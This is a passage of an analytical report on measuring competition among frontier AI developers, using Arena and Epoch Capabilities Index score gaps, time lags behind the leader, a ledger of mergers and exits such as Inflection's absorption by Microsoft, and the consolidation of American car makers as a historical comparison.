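A user of the Arena website types in a question and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The user then votes for the more helpful one, as *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes. To turn the votes into scores, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each model a rating, R, and adjusts all the ratings until this formula fits the votes as closely as possible:

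chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two models with the same rating should each win half the votes, and a model that is 400 points ahead should win ten out of eleven. The method can compare two models that were never matched directly by using their results against shared opponents.

Stanford HAI published each leading developer's best score as of March 2026. We calculated the last column below by applying the formula to these scores.

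| Developer | Arena score | Points behind Anthropic | Expected share of votes against Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,503 | 0 | – |
| xAI | 1,495 | 8 | 49% |
| Google | 1,494 | 9 | 49% |
| OpenAI | 1,481 | 22 | 47% |
| Alibaba | 1,449 | 54 | 42% |
| DeepSeek | 1,424 | 79 | 39% |
| Mistral | 1,416 | 87 | 38% |
| Meta | 1,335 | 168 | 28% |

The top four developers are within 22 points, so Anthropic's best model would beat OpenAI's in about 53 votes out of 100. The top six are within 79 points, and Anthropic's best model would beat DeepSeek's in about 61 votes out of 100. Stanford HAI says that four companies are within 25 points but then lists six, which may be why some press reports have wrongly put all six within 25 points.

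The leading scores used to be much further apart. In early 2023, OpenAI led Google by 205 points, equivalent to winning 76% of votes. In the 2025 edition of the AI Index, the top four developers were within about 97 points of each other, so the first would win 64% of votes against the fourth (own arithmetic).

Very small gaps are meaningless because they could easily be due to chance. Google is one point behind xAI, and by our calculation it would take roughly 460,000 votes directly comparing their models to distinguish that gap from chance at the usual 95% confidence level. A 22-point gap would take about a thousand.

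Percentage gaps between Arena scores don't mean much at any size, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Stanford HAI reports that the best American model leads the best Chinese one by 2.7%, which is 39 points on scores of 1,503 and 1,464. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every score, the same votes would produce a lead of 8.4%. The useful figure is the American model's win rate against the Chinese one, which is 56% in both cases (own arithmetic).

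A narrow Arena gap may also result from the questions users ask. If most users ask things that every leading model answers well, their votes depend largely on taste, and a model that is far better at hard problems gains little. Stanford HAI warns that voters' preferences may not match correctness and may favour longer answers or a particular style.

### Private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025), the best-known criticism of the Arena, found that the site let a small group of preferred developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period the paper covered.

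The best of several versions' scores is usually higher than a typical one, even if the versions are equally good, because some get more favorable votes by chance. Singh and colleagues showed mathematically that selecting the best score breaks the Bradley-Terry model's assumption of unbiased sampling. In their simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. They also got higher scores when they submitted several private versions to the real Arena, and they warn that the advantage can arise even when the underlying models are identical.

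The simulated gain of 100 points is larger than the gap between Anthropic and DeepSeek in March 2026, but it is probably not all luck. If the ten scores follow a normal distribution, the best is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points implies a standard deviation of about 65 points (own arithmetic). That is a lot for versions that differ only in which users voted on them, so some of the gain would have to come from versions that voters actually prefer.

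Arena rejected the criticism, replying that it publishes scores only for models that developers release and that any developer was welcome to submit more models for testing. The first point is a fair answer to the worry that a public score might belong to a model nobody can use. It is a weaker answer to the concern about selection, since a developer would still release whichever version had done best in private. Stanford HAI also cites the same study's finding that training on more Arena-style data improves results on tests derived from the Arena, so a high rank may partly reflect training on similar data.

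Private testing affects comparisons less when developers all do it equally, because their scores rise together. It matters more when a shock leads one developer to test less than the others. With the standard deviation above, a developer that cut its testing from ten versions to three to save money would lose about 45 points (own arithmetic). On the March 2026 scores, that would move the leader from first place to fourth, even if its models were as good as before.

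### How the ECI is built

The ECI avoids votes altogether. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that it borrows a technique from educational testing that compares students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the score changes with capability. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which are equally difficult but have slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 more on ARC-AGI.

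Epoch AI estimates all three quantities at once from a large table of results. The table has many gaps because few models have been run on every test, but enough models share tests to link the rest. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the full method. Google DeepMind funded the paper, and some of the company's researchers co-wrote it. This is a possible conflict of interest because the index ranks Google's models, but Epoch AI says in its *Overview* that the index is an independent product.

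Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As on the Arena, the zero is arbitrary, so percentage gaps are meaningless, but point gaps are easier to interpret. If both models are close to the benchmark's difficulty, an 8-point lead could mean scoring 70% instead of 30% on ARC-AGI, or 58% instead of 42% on WeirdML (own arithmetic).

Epoch AI leaves chess-style ratings out of the ECI, so agreement between the ECI and the Arena is real evidence. But developers can also raise their ECI scores by training with particular benchmarks in mind. A model needs at least four benchmark results between 10% and 90% to get an ECI score.

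Scores shift slightly whenever Epoch AI refits the index. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 in the late May 2026 edition and 152.6 in a later one. Comparing scores from different editions can therefore create or remove a gap of two or three points.

The table below shows each developer's best score among models released by each date (our own selection and arithmetic). All scores come from Epoch AI's later edition.

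| Developer | Best ECI, 15 March 2026 | Points behind leader | Best ECI, 2 August 2026 | Points behind leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 158.6 | 0 | 161.7 | 0.8 |
| Anthropic | 155.0 | 3.6 | 162.5 | 0 |
| Google | 154.6 | 3.9 | 154.6 | 7.9 |
| xAI | 152.1 | 6.5 | 153.9 | 8.6 |
| Moonshot | 148.2 | 10.3 | 157.3 | 5.2 |
| Alibaba | 147.2 | 11.4 | 156.4 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek | 146.5 | 12.1 | 154.4 | 8.1 |
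| Meta | 133.0 | 25.5 | 154.3 | 8.2 |

In March, OpenAI led on the ECI but came fourth on the Arena, probably in large part because different models were tested. OpenAI's ECI score is for GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out on 5 March and is missing from Stanford HAI's chart of the top 15 Arena models. The chart does include a version of GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's ECI score of 153.3 would have put OpenAI third on the ECI, behind Anthropic and Google.

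Four developers were within 10 points of the leader in March and eight in August. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, missed the March cut-off by a third of a point, so the exact count means little, but the number clearly rose. The increase did not last. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September, and Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November. That moved the cut-off to 164, and every developer in the table except Anthropic and OpenAI would have needed to gain more than 6 points since August to reach it. As with a moving compute threshold, one very good model can push other developers out of the group even if their own models don't get worse.

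### From a score gap to a time lag

Policymakers often want to know how far a developer is behind the leader in months rather than points. To find out, an analyst looks up when the leader first passed the developer's best score.

On 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model in the ECI was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. The best closed model, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 159.4, nearly 8 points higher. The frontier first passed 151.6 on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so Kimi K2.6 was 6.3 months behind (our calculation from the May edition).

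Epoch AI made this comparison for every day from January to late May 2026 and found that open-weight models trailed by an average of four months and 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. These two averages seem inconsistent, because at the frontier's average pace of 14 points a year, a four-month lag should equal less than 5 points (own arithmetic).

The main reason is that Epoch AI used a more lenient rule for the months than for the points. The 8 points are the difference between best estimates. For the months, Epoch AI allowed for uncertainty by resampling its benchmark data many times and refitting the index each time. It counted an open model as level with an earlier leader if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of these refits. An open model can therefore count as level with a leader that scores a few points higher. If Kimi K2.6 passed this test against GPT-5.2 Pro,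 which scored 2.6 points more, its lag would drop from 6.3 months to 3.7 (own arithmetic).

When Epoch AI required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag grew to six months. At 14 points a year, six months equals 7 points, close to the 8 Epoch AI measured.

The rest of the mismatch arises because the frontier moves in jumps. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 133.0 when it was released in April 2025, 11.6 points behind the leader. At the average pace, that gap would equal a lag of ten months. The true lag was under seven months, because OpenAI's o1-mini had raised the best score from 130.0 to 136.6 in a single day in September 2024 (own arithmetic). Release dates therefore give a better measure of lag than converting points into months.

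Epoch AI's previous estimate, from October 2025, was a lag of three months and about 7 points. The new figures are slightly higher, but 7 points is still inside the new interval, so this is weak evidence that the open models had fallen further behind.

The true lag is probably longer than four months. Epoch AI says that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at the public ones. It also says that closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but notes that outside firms that host open models sometimes run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap on private tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026.

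None of these lags is the lag of a single developer. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai each had the best open-weight model at some point between January and May 2026. If two of them had closed and the third had kept up the pace, the four-month lag might hardly have changed.

Lags also grow when releases stop, even if the gaps in points don't change. If a shock led every developer to put off its next model by three months, every developer behind the leader would fall three months further behind, because its best score would be three months older. Someone watching only the lags would conclude that the leader was pulling away. *How far behind are open models?* raises a related problem. DeepSeek's R1 took 4.3 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, but it isn't obvious whether that describes the gap in September 2024, when o1-preview came out, or in January 2025, when R1 did.

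### New leaders and new leading models

The top place on the ECI changes often. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* (2026) reports an Epoch AI analysis that found 17 changes of lead since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. GPT-4 had led for about a year. Since then, the median leading model has stayed on top for about seven weeks, and the longest-lasting, OpenAI's o1, for a little over three months. The Decoder takes this as a sign of much fiercer competition.

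That turnover overstates how often the lead passed between competing developers. Epoch AI's table of record scores, which runs to September 2026, contains the same 17 changes up to June, if the arrival of Claude 3 Opus counts as the first. In eight of them, one OpenAI model replaced another. The other nine moved the lead from one developer to another, and only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have ever held it. From February 2024 to June 2026, OpenAI led for about 80% of the time, Anthropic for 15% and Google for 5% (own calculation).

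The contrast is sharpest in the first half of 2026. From 11 December 2025 to 9 June 2026, four OpenAI models held the top place in turn, for an average of 45 days each. This turnover would have looked the same if no other developer had been operating.

Globaia counts 12 changes of lead between developers up to November. The nine changes plus OpenAI's return to the lead in September and Anthropic's in November make 11. A refit of the index could explain the difference, since the lead sometimes changed by a tiny margin. Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026 by 0.8 points, and the overtaken model's score of 161.7 is well inside Claude Fable 5's 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8.

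A leader from outside this group would be better evidence of new competition. Epoch AI found that every model at the ECI frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months and always by at least four. So not all of the eight developers within 10 points of the lead in August could plausibly take it next.

### Meta's fall and return

Meta fell far behind the leading developer without leaving the frontier for good. In July 2024, its Llama 3.1-405B was 1 point behind the leader on the ECI. In April 2025, Llama 4 Maverick was nearly 12 points behind. Critics said Meta had used specially tuned versions to improve Llama 4's leaderboard rankings, which the company disputed. For the next year, Meta released no model that appears in Epoch AI's table. By 7 April 2026, it was 25.5 points and almost 19 months behind.

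Muse Spark came out the next day, cutting the gap to 6 points and the lag to under five months (own arithmetic). It was the first model from Meta's reorganised AI laboratory, according to O'Reilly's *Radar Trends to Watch* (2026). Stanford HAI's AI Index had noted that Meta's Arena scores had been flat since early 2025. It correctly attributed this to a slowdown in competitive releases and allowed that new models might be on the way.

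Treating a 20-point gap as an exit would have removed Meta from the list of frontier developers a few months before it came back. Dropping any developer that had released no new model for twelve months would have removed Meta for only about two days, because Llama 4 Maverick and Muse Spark were released 367 days apart.

Meta could afford to rebuild because its advertising business pays for its research. The same scores from an independent developer during a shock would be a much worse sign, because investors would have to pay for a year of work without results when lenders were already nervous.

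Meta has fallen further behind the leader since its return. Muse Spark 1.1, released in July, scored 1.8 points more than Muse Spark, but the leader improved faster, and the gap grew from 6 points to 8.

### What a wider or narrower gap can mean

The gap between two developers changes by the leader's gain minus the follower's, so interpreting a change requires knowing how much each one gained. Meta was silent from April 2025 to April 2026, and its gap to the leader widened by 13.9 points entirely because the leader improved. Between March and August 2026, the gap between first and fifth place narrowed from 10.3 points to 7.9, because the fifth-best score rose by 6.4 points while the best rose by 3.9 (own arithmetic).

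The gap could have narrowed just as much while the frontier barely moved, as theory predicts when a shortage of money holds back the leader most. The two cases are easy to tell apart from the leader's own score, but not from the gap alone.

The gap can also narrow for two reasons unrelated to how good the models are. The leader may be holding back its best model for safety or commercial reasons, so the gap between released models understates its lead. Or the test may have become too easy, which is a particular risk on the Arena. If the gap narrows on the Arena but not on the ECI, easy Arena questions are the more likely explanation.

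A widening gap is just as ambiguous. The leader may have made an unusual jump, as Anthropic apparently did in November 2026, in which case the followers may be improving as fast as before. The followers may instead have run short of money or spent less on tuning their models for the test. Or one of the top five developers may have closed, which moves a weaker one into fifth place.

A developer's closure is hard to see in the scores unless someone removes it from the list. When a developer stops training, its best score stays in the table, and its gap to the leader grows exactly as fast as the leader improves. Meta's scores followed the same pattern for twelve months.

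## Records of mergers, exits and new entrants

Leaderboards and tables of training runs keep a developer's old models long after it has stopped making new ones. To remove it at the right moment, an analyst needs a record of what happened to it. The simplest form is a ledger with one line for each arrival or departure:

number at the end = number at the start + entrants − closures − withdrawals − absorptions

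A developer closes when it shuts down. It withdraws when it stays in business but stops training at frontier scale. It is absorbed when another firm takes over its training work.

Suppose a year begins with six developers. One buys another, a third goes bankrupt, a fourth switches to reselling other firms' models, and a start-up trains its first large model. The year ends with 6 + 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 4 developers (own example). A developer that sells its research team in spring and shuts down in autumn has left only once, so each departure gets one label.

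### Rules for awkward cases

Two analysts will reach different totals unless they agree on how to treat unusual deals. These rules follow from counting developers by their controlling owner:

- A minority stake changes nothing.
- If one frontier developer buys another, subtract one, even if both teams go on training.
- If the buyer is not a frontier developer, leave the number alone for as long as the acquired team keeps training at frontier scale.
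- If a firm hires most of a developer's research team, treat the deal as a purchase, whatever the contracts call it.
- If a developer releases nothing for a year, mark it as dormant and look for further evidence before removing it. Meta came back after 367 days.

Each entry in the ledger should also give the dates of the announcement, the legal completion and the last frontier-scale training run. It should record where the staff, computing capacity and model weights went, because that helps to distinguish consolidation from a slowdown. The weights matter mainly to customers, who can keep using a model after its developer has gone if someone still has the right to run it.

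### Inflection survived as a company

In March 2024, Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection AI's staff, including two of its three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. It also bought a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology. Inflection kept its name, its chatbot Pi and ownership of its models. Inflection AI's *The new Inflection* (2024) presents the deal as a shift to custom models for corporate customers.

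An exit is hard to detect in ordinary company records. Inflection had 50 to 70 people at the start of 2024, its new chief executive, Sean White, said in Axios' *Inflection caps its Pi chatbot amid enterprise pivot* (2024). It now has roughly 60, according to Observer's *Inflection AI’s Second Act With CEO Sean White* (2026), although nearly the whole team left in between. The company also launched a new product, Pi Journeys, in July 2026 (Inflection AI, 2026).

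The fullest account of the deal is *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Microsoft argued that it had only hired people on the open labour market, that each employee had chosen individually, and that Inflection was still free to develop and sell its products. The CMA replied that a business consists of its activities, not the legal entity that carries them on. It reasoned that AI technology goes out of date quickly without the team that develops it, so whoever takes the team takes the core of the business. It concluded that Microsoft had in substance acquired Inflection's ability to develop models and chatbots. Microsoft promised in the agreements to lend some of the engineers back to Inflection for technical support during a transition period, which supports this view.

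But the CMA was deciding whether a merger had taken place, a slightly different question from whether Inflection had stopped training at frontier scale. Better evidence on the second question came a year later, when White told Tech Brew (2025) that Inflection had a new family of models but would not join the race to build systems with 500,000 or a million chips. Observer reports that Inflection has raised no new funding since the deal. The ledger can therefore record an absorption on 19 March 2024.

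Inflection's last qualifying training run is less certain. The company reported that Inflection-2 took 10^25 FLOP and that its successor, Inflection-2.5, took 40% of GPT-4's compute. On Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that would be only 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, but Epoch AI put Inflection-2.5 at 10^25 FLOP because it beat Inflection-2 on many benchmarks.

Microsoft got Inflection's team, the right to use its technology, and computing clusters. Inflection-2.5 went on sale through Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft is not on Epoch AI's list, so the number of frontier developers fell by one, even though most of what Inflection had built stayed in use. If Microsoft's own models cross the threshold, it will count as a new entrant, perhaps partly because of the people it hired in 2024.

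### Two big deals that removed no developer

SpaceX's purchase of xAI was far larger. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (Gerut, 2026) reported it on 2 February 2026. Many headlines called it a merger, but *Musk merges SpaceX with xAI* (Forrester, 2026) quotes a SpaceX statement saying that it had acquired xAI. The deal left the number of frontier developers unchanged, because SpaceX launched rockets and sold satellite internet but trained no frontier models. An analyst who subtracts one for every merger would therefore undercount.

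The computing capacity needs a separate entry. SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to rent Nvidia chips to the start-up Reflection AI for $150 million a month, and Google and Anthropic had already committed $26 billion, according to International Business Times UK's *Another AI Firm Is Paying SpaceX $6.3B for Nvidia Compute* (2026). SpaceX, which owns xAI, is therefore supplying some of its capacity to xAI's rivals. If it rented out so much that xAI could no longer train large models, xAI would have left the frontier without closing or selling anything. That has not happened so far. xAI's best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by 1.8 points between March and August, so it released a better model after the purchase.

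Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face also leaves the number of frontier developers unchanged, because Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, is not one of them. *AI in 2026* (Shivam, 2026) gives the price as $12.93 billion. If Nvidia had bought Mistral instead, the count would have fallen by one, since both are on Epoch AI's list. The purchase could still affect the evidence for the count, because Epoch AI looks for large models among the most-downloaded ones on Hugging Face, and a company on its list would own that site.

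Partnerships are harder to classify, and the CMA has treated the one between Microsoft and OpenAI in two ways. In the Inflection case, it counted OpenAI's products as Microsoft's, reasoning that Microsoft's 2019 investment gave it material influence over OpenAI's policy. Six months later, it decided that the partnership did not qualify for investigation as a merger, according to the timeline in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). The ledger lists the two firms separately throughout, under the rule about minority stakes.

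### The 12 developers in late 2026

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of 12 developers is the natural first entry, but it needs correcting. Inflection had exited more than a year earlier, so at most 11 of the 12 were active. Someone who started from 12 and noticed Inflection's absence in December 2026 would date its exit almost three years late, just after lenders became nervous.

New models from the largest developers are easy to find. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* covers releases from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in November 2026 and a recent leading model from Google. These models have no public compute estimates, but 10^25 FLOP is now a low threshold for companies this large.

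| Developer | Status in late 2026 | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | active | Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on a capability index in November | PYMNTS |
| Google | active | Gemini 4 Carbon held first place before that | PYMNTS |
| OpenAI | active | GPT-6 Cyber, for approved security customers | PYMNTS |
| Meta | active | Muse Ember, a cheap model for repetitive tasks | PYMNTS |
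| xAI | active | higher ECI score in August than in March | Epoch AI's capability index |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | active, scale unknown | best open-weight model at some point between January and May | Epoch AI's capability index |
| Mistral | open | Arena score of 1,416 in March | Stanford HAI |
| NVIDIA, ByteDance, Huawei, Aramco | open | one model each above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025 | Epoch AI |
| Inflection | left in March 2024 | Microsoft took over its team | CMA |

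Muse Ember is weak evidence on its own, because a cheap model may have needed little training. The stronger evidence for Meta's place at the frontier is Muse Spark and its July successor, which scored about as well as xAI's best model.

The status of five developers is unresolved. The models on record for NVIDIA, ByteDance, Huawei and Aramco date from mid-2025 or earlier, and it is unclear whether any of the four has trained another one since. Mistral's Arena score makes it likely to remain in the count, but the score doesn't show when Mistral trained the model or how much compute it used. Recording any of the five as an exit would mistake missing evidence for consolidation.

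A developer's models can remain available after it closes, so their availability doesn't show that it is still operating. Shivam reports that the Indian company Sarvam AI began offering DeepSeek, Kimi and Z.ai's GLM models on its own servers in November 2026. Sarvam could have offered the same downloaded GLM weights even if Z.ai had closed the month before.

### New laboratories

Researchers have been leaving the big technology companies to found their own laboratories, often called neolabs. In October 2026, Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cited The Economist's count of 29 neolabs founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion in total. Fewer than 35% of them, or at most ten (own arithmetic), had released a commercial product. Slightly more than half had published code, often as a research demonstration. The venture-capital firm Radical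 Ventures counts more than 40 neolabs and $40 billion, but over three years.

Much of the money went to very few companies. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has raised $8 billion. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, has raised $2 billion. If both are among the 29, the other 27 have raised an average of about $480 million each (own arithmetic).

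That would easily pay for a training run of 10^25 FLOP. Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train, and Epoch AI estimates that it took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The same money would not pay for a place among the leaders, since the largest cluster of chips already cost roughly $3 billion at the start of 2025. A surge of new laboratories could therefore raise the count of developers above a fixed threshold without putting more pressure on those at the top.

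A laboratory could be added to the ledger when it is founded, raises a billion dollars, rents enough chips, or releases a model. A release is the best test, provided that the laboratory trained the model itself and there is evidence that the training run passed the threshold. Renting enough chips is not sufficient. For example, Reflection AI's monthly payment to SpaceX would cover several training runs the size of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but the company might use all of that computing power for experiments or for serving customers.

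Thinking Machines passed through most of these stages in public. It raised its $2 billion in 2025 and launched Tinker, a service for adapting AI models, which did not make it a developer because it had no model of its own yet. In July 2026 it released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at a time. According to CzechCrunch's *Vybral 40 miliard, pak ho skoro rozložily vnitřní spory*, the company admits that Inkling is not the strongest model on the market, and it scores below some freely available Chinese models in tests.

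Thinking Machines' Inkling would need about 41 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP in pre-training, compared with the 15.6 trillion implied by Epoch AI's estimate for Llama 3.1-405B (own arithmetic). Reinforcement learning could make up part of the difference. Without figures for Inkling's training tokens or reinforcement learning compute, Thinking Machines is only a plausible entrant.

A test based on releases misses laboratories that don't release their models. SSI has said that its only product will be a safe superintelligence, so it could train at frontier scale for years without releasing anything. New York's register might also miss it because of the revenue test. Any count of entrants is therefore a minimum.

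### Net change since mid-2025

Besides the neolabs, some older firms have become more serious contenders. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026, with 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active for each token. By our calculation, it would need about 30 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. Microsoft introduced seven models of its own in June. Three Chinese developers outside Epoch AI's list, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, were within 10 ECI points of the leader in August.

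Whether these firms count as entrants depends on the rule. Under a strict rule, a developer counts only if public evidence puts one of its own models above 10^25 FLOP. Under a loose rule, a developer also counts if its best model is within 10 ECI points of the leader or has roughly a trillion parameters. The same rule has to apply at both dates, so DeepSeek belongs in the opening count under the loose rule. Its R1 model was only five Arena points behind the leader in February 2025.

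| | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| Active in mid-2025 | 11 | 12 |
| Entrants | 0 | 4 (Alibaba, Amazon, Moonshot, Thinking Machines) |
| Known exits | 0 | 0 |
| **Active in December 2026** | **11** | **16** |
| Active if all five open cases had stopped | 6 | 11 |

By our count, the net change in the number of frontier developers is zero under the strict rule and plus four under the loose one. The strict figure would be plus one if Alibaba used more than 10^25 FLOP to train Qwen3-Max. The gain of four is generous, because Alibaba was already training large models in mid-2025 and may belong in the opening count, and Amazon already had its earlier Nova models. Of the four entrants, only Thinking Machines is a new company. Microsoft would be a fifth entrant if any of its models is large enough.

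The five open cases in the last row matter more to the count than the choice of rule. If all five developers had stopped training, the net change would be minus five under the strict rule and minus one under the loose one. That is unlikely, but finding out what they are doing would improve the count more than another month of watching start-ups.

### Which date to use

The same deal can appear in the records at several times. The announcement and expected completion of the deal between Nvidia and Hugging Face are at least three months apart. Other deals take effect before officials begin to examine them.

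| Deal | Agreed or announced | Completed | Change in frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | 19 March 2024 | the same day | −1 |
| SpaceX and xAI | 2 February 2026 | the same day | 0 |
| AMD and World Labs | September 2026 | 13 November 2026 | 0 |
| Nvidia and Hugging Face | September 2026 | expected in the first half of 2027 | 0 |

Public records in Nevada confirm the date of xAI's merger with SpaceX, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Merges SpaceX and xAI in Deal Valued at $1.25 Trillion*. The CMA's *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024) shows that the CMA opened its inquiry into the Inflection deal on 16 July 2024 and cleared the deal on 4 September. The clearance came five and a half months after Inflection's team had moved to Microsoft.

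World Labs is a neolab that builds models of three-dimensional environments. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy it in September 2026, completed the purchase on 13 November and announced the completion three days later, according to ABC Money's *AMD Closes $8.2bn World Labs Deal, Hires Fei-Fei Li* (2026). Sorting deals by completion date would put this one after October's rise in borrowing costs, although the companies agreed to it before then. The agreement date is therefore the right one for studying what caused a deal, but the count of developers should use the date when control passed or training stopped.

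World Labs also lost its independence without ending its research. DQ Channels' *AMD Acquires World Labs to Strengthen Its AI Ambitions* reports that the team will continue to work on models inside AMD. If World Labs had been a frontier developer, the number of frontier developers would have stayed the same unless that work later stopped.

A developer rarely announces that it has trained its last large model, and it may not know this at the time. White's remark about the race for chips came a year after Microsoft hired his predecessors. Analysts should therefore expect to revise their exit counts for recent months upwards, much as statistical offices revise early estimates of economic growth.

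### Exits during a boom

None of the deals above required a crash. *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that xAI was "saddled with billions of dollars in debt" and had little revenue when SpaceX bought it. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had a very small share of chatbot visits in Britain, and Microsoft told the CMA that subscriptions were unlikely to pay for Inflection's model development. Apple had plenty of money, but Shivam reports that after delays to its own AI plans, it announced in January 2026 that it would base its future models on Google's Gemini. Apple was never on Epoch AI's list, but a frontier developer could withdraw just as quietly.

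Thinking Machines nearly disappeared before it released a model. CzechCrunch reports that a funding round at a valuation of nearly $50 billion collapsed in January 2026, while the founders were fighting among themselves. Mark Zuckerberg offered to buy the company and some founders were in favour, but Murati refused. If she had sold the company that autumn instead, many observers would have blamed the credit markets.

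A developer's sale price is only a rough guide to whether it was in distress. AMD paid about $8.2 billion for World Labs, which in January had discussed raising money at a valuation of around $5 billion. Microsoft paid about $650 million in the Inflection deal, during a boom, which was 16% of the $4 billion at which investors had valued Inflection, but the comparison is imperfect because Microsoft did not buy the company. Observer (2026) reports that SpaceX's purchase valued xAI at $250 billion, slightly more than its previous funding round, but Musk ran both companies, so the price is weak evidence of what an independent buyer would have paid.

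Smaller developers have been merging too. According to the investment firm NEA, the software company SAP bought Prior Labs, a specialist in models for tabular data, in May 2026. The Canadian developer Cohere's merger with Aleph Alpha of Germany was in its final stages in November, according to BetaKit's *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (2026). If someone started recording such deals only after a shock, the list would look alarming within months because they would have no earlier rate to compare it with.

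For frontier developers, that earlier rate is very uncertain. Inflection is the only known exit among the 12 since the start of 2024. Twelve developers over three years make at most 36 developer-years, so the rate is about 3% a year, or somewhat higher because several reached the threshold partway through the period. One exit is statistically compatible with true annual rates from almost zero to about 15%. With 11 developers, the chance of two or more exits in an ordinary year is about 4% if the true rate is 3%, and about 51% if it is 15% (own arithmetic, assuming independent exits and that the five open cases are still training). Two exits in the year after a shock could therefore be strong evidence of consolidation or an ordinary result, depending on the true rate.

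## Earlier industries that lost producers: cars, memory chips and hard disks

One known exit in three years is little evidence of how a frontier changes when producers disappear. The memory-chip, hard-disk and American car industries each shrank from many producers to a handful, and there are records of how fast their products improved. A financial crash hit the car and memory-chip industries partway through their consolidation. The hard-disk industry consolidated without one, so it shows how producers disappear when credit is not scarce.

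### Cars in the Great Depression

American factories built more than 5.6 million cars and trucks in 1929 but only 1.3 million in 1932, according to EBSCO's *American automobile industry in the 1930s*. *R&D and the American Corporation before World War II* (Langlois, 2019) reports that by 1933 the industry had 58% as many plants as in 1929.

Two other records let us compare the number of producers with the pace of improvement. In *Quality-Adjusted Prices for the American Automobile Industry*, Raff and Trajtenberg (1996) counted the manufacturers in tables that trade magazines printed for the New York Auto Show. In *Hedonic Price Indexes With Automotive Examples*, Andrew Court, an economist at the car makers' association, traced cars from eight manufacturing groups back to 1920. He chose cars of about the same weight and length, so their prices are roughly comparable. The last column is this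 report's own arithmetic.

| Year | Manufacturers (nearest year counted) | Average price of comparable cars | Average horsepower | Price per horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 126 | $2,877 | 43 | $67 |
| 1925 | 93 (1924) | $1,387 | 50 | $28 |
| 1930 | 45 | $1,118 | 64 | $17 |
| 1935 | 30 (1934) | $806 | 83 | $9.70 |
| 1939 | 22 (1938) | $795 | 85 | $9.40 |

The number of car manufacturers was falling by 14% a year long before the 1929 crash, from 122 in 1922 to 48 in 1928. It fell at the same rate in the worst years of the Depression, from 45 in 1930 to 33 in 1932 (own arithmetic). Somebody who began counting in 1929 would have blamed the Depression for exits that the earlier trend predicted. The effect of the crash is easier to see in market shares. Ford, General Motors and Chrysler had 74% of sales in 1929 and 87% in 1935, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Hausman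 examines the auto industry during the Great Depression*, so the other manufacturers' combined share halved.

Cars meanwhile kept improving. US consumer prices fell by about 18% between 1930 and 1935, and adjusted for that, the price per horsepower fell by 7 to 8% a year. It had fallen by 8% a year in the second half of the 1920s (own arithmetic). Horsepower is a crude measure, but other specifications also improved. According to Court's approximate figures, the top speed of one leading make doubled from 40 to 80 miles an hour between 1925 and 1935, while its two-door sedan became 16% cheaper.

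Up to 1935, the car industry seems to have consolidated without a slowdown. Over the next four years, however, the price per horsepower barely changed. Weaker competition may have begun to slow progress by then, or the car may have matured. Four years of data on eight manufacturers are too few to tell which. Raff and Trajtenberg found that most of the real improvement between 1906 and 1982 had happened by 1940. They estimate that quality-adjusted prices fell by an average of 5% a year from 1906 to 1940.

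#### Which plants closed

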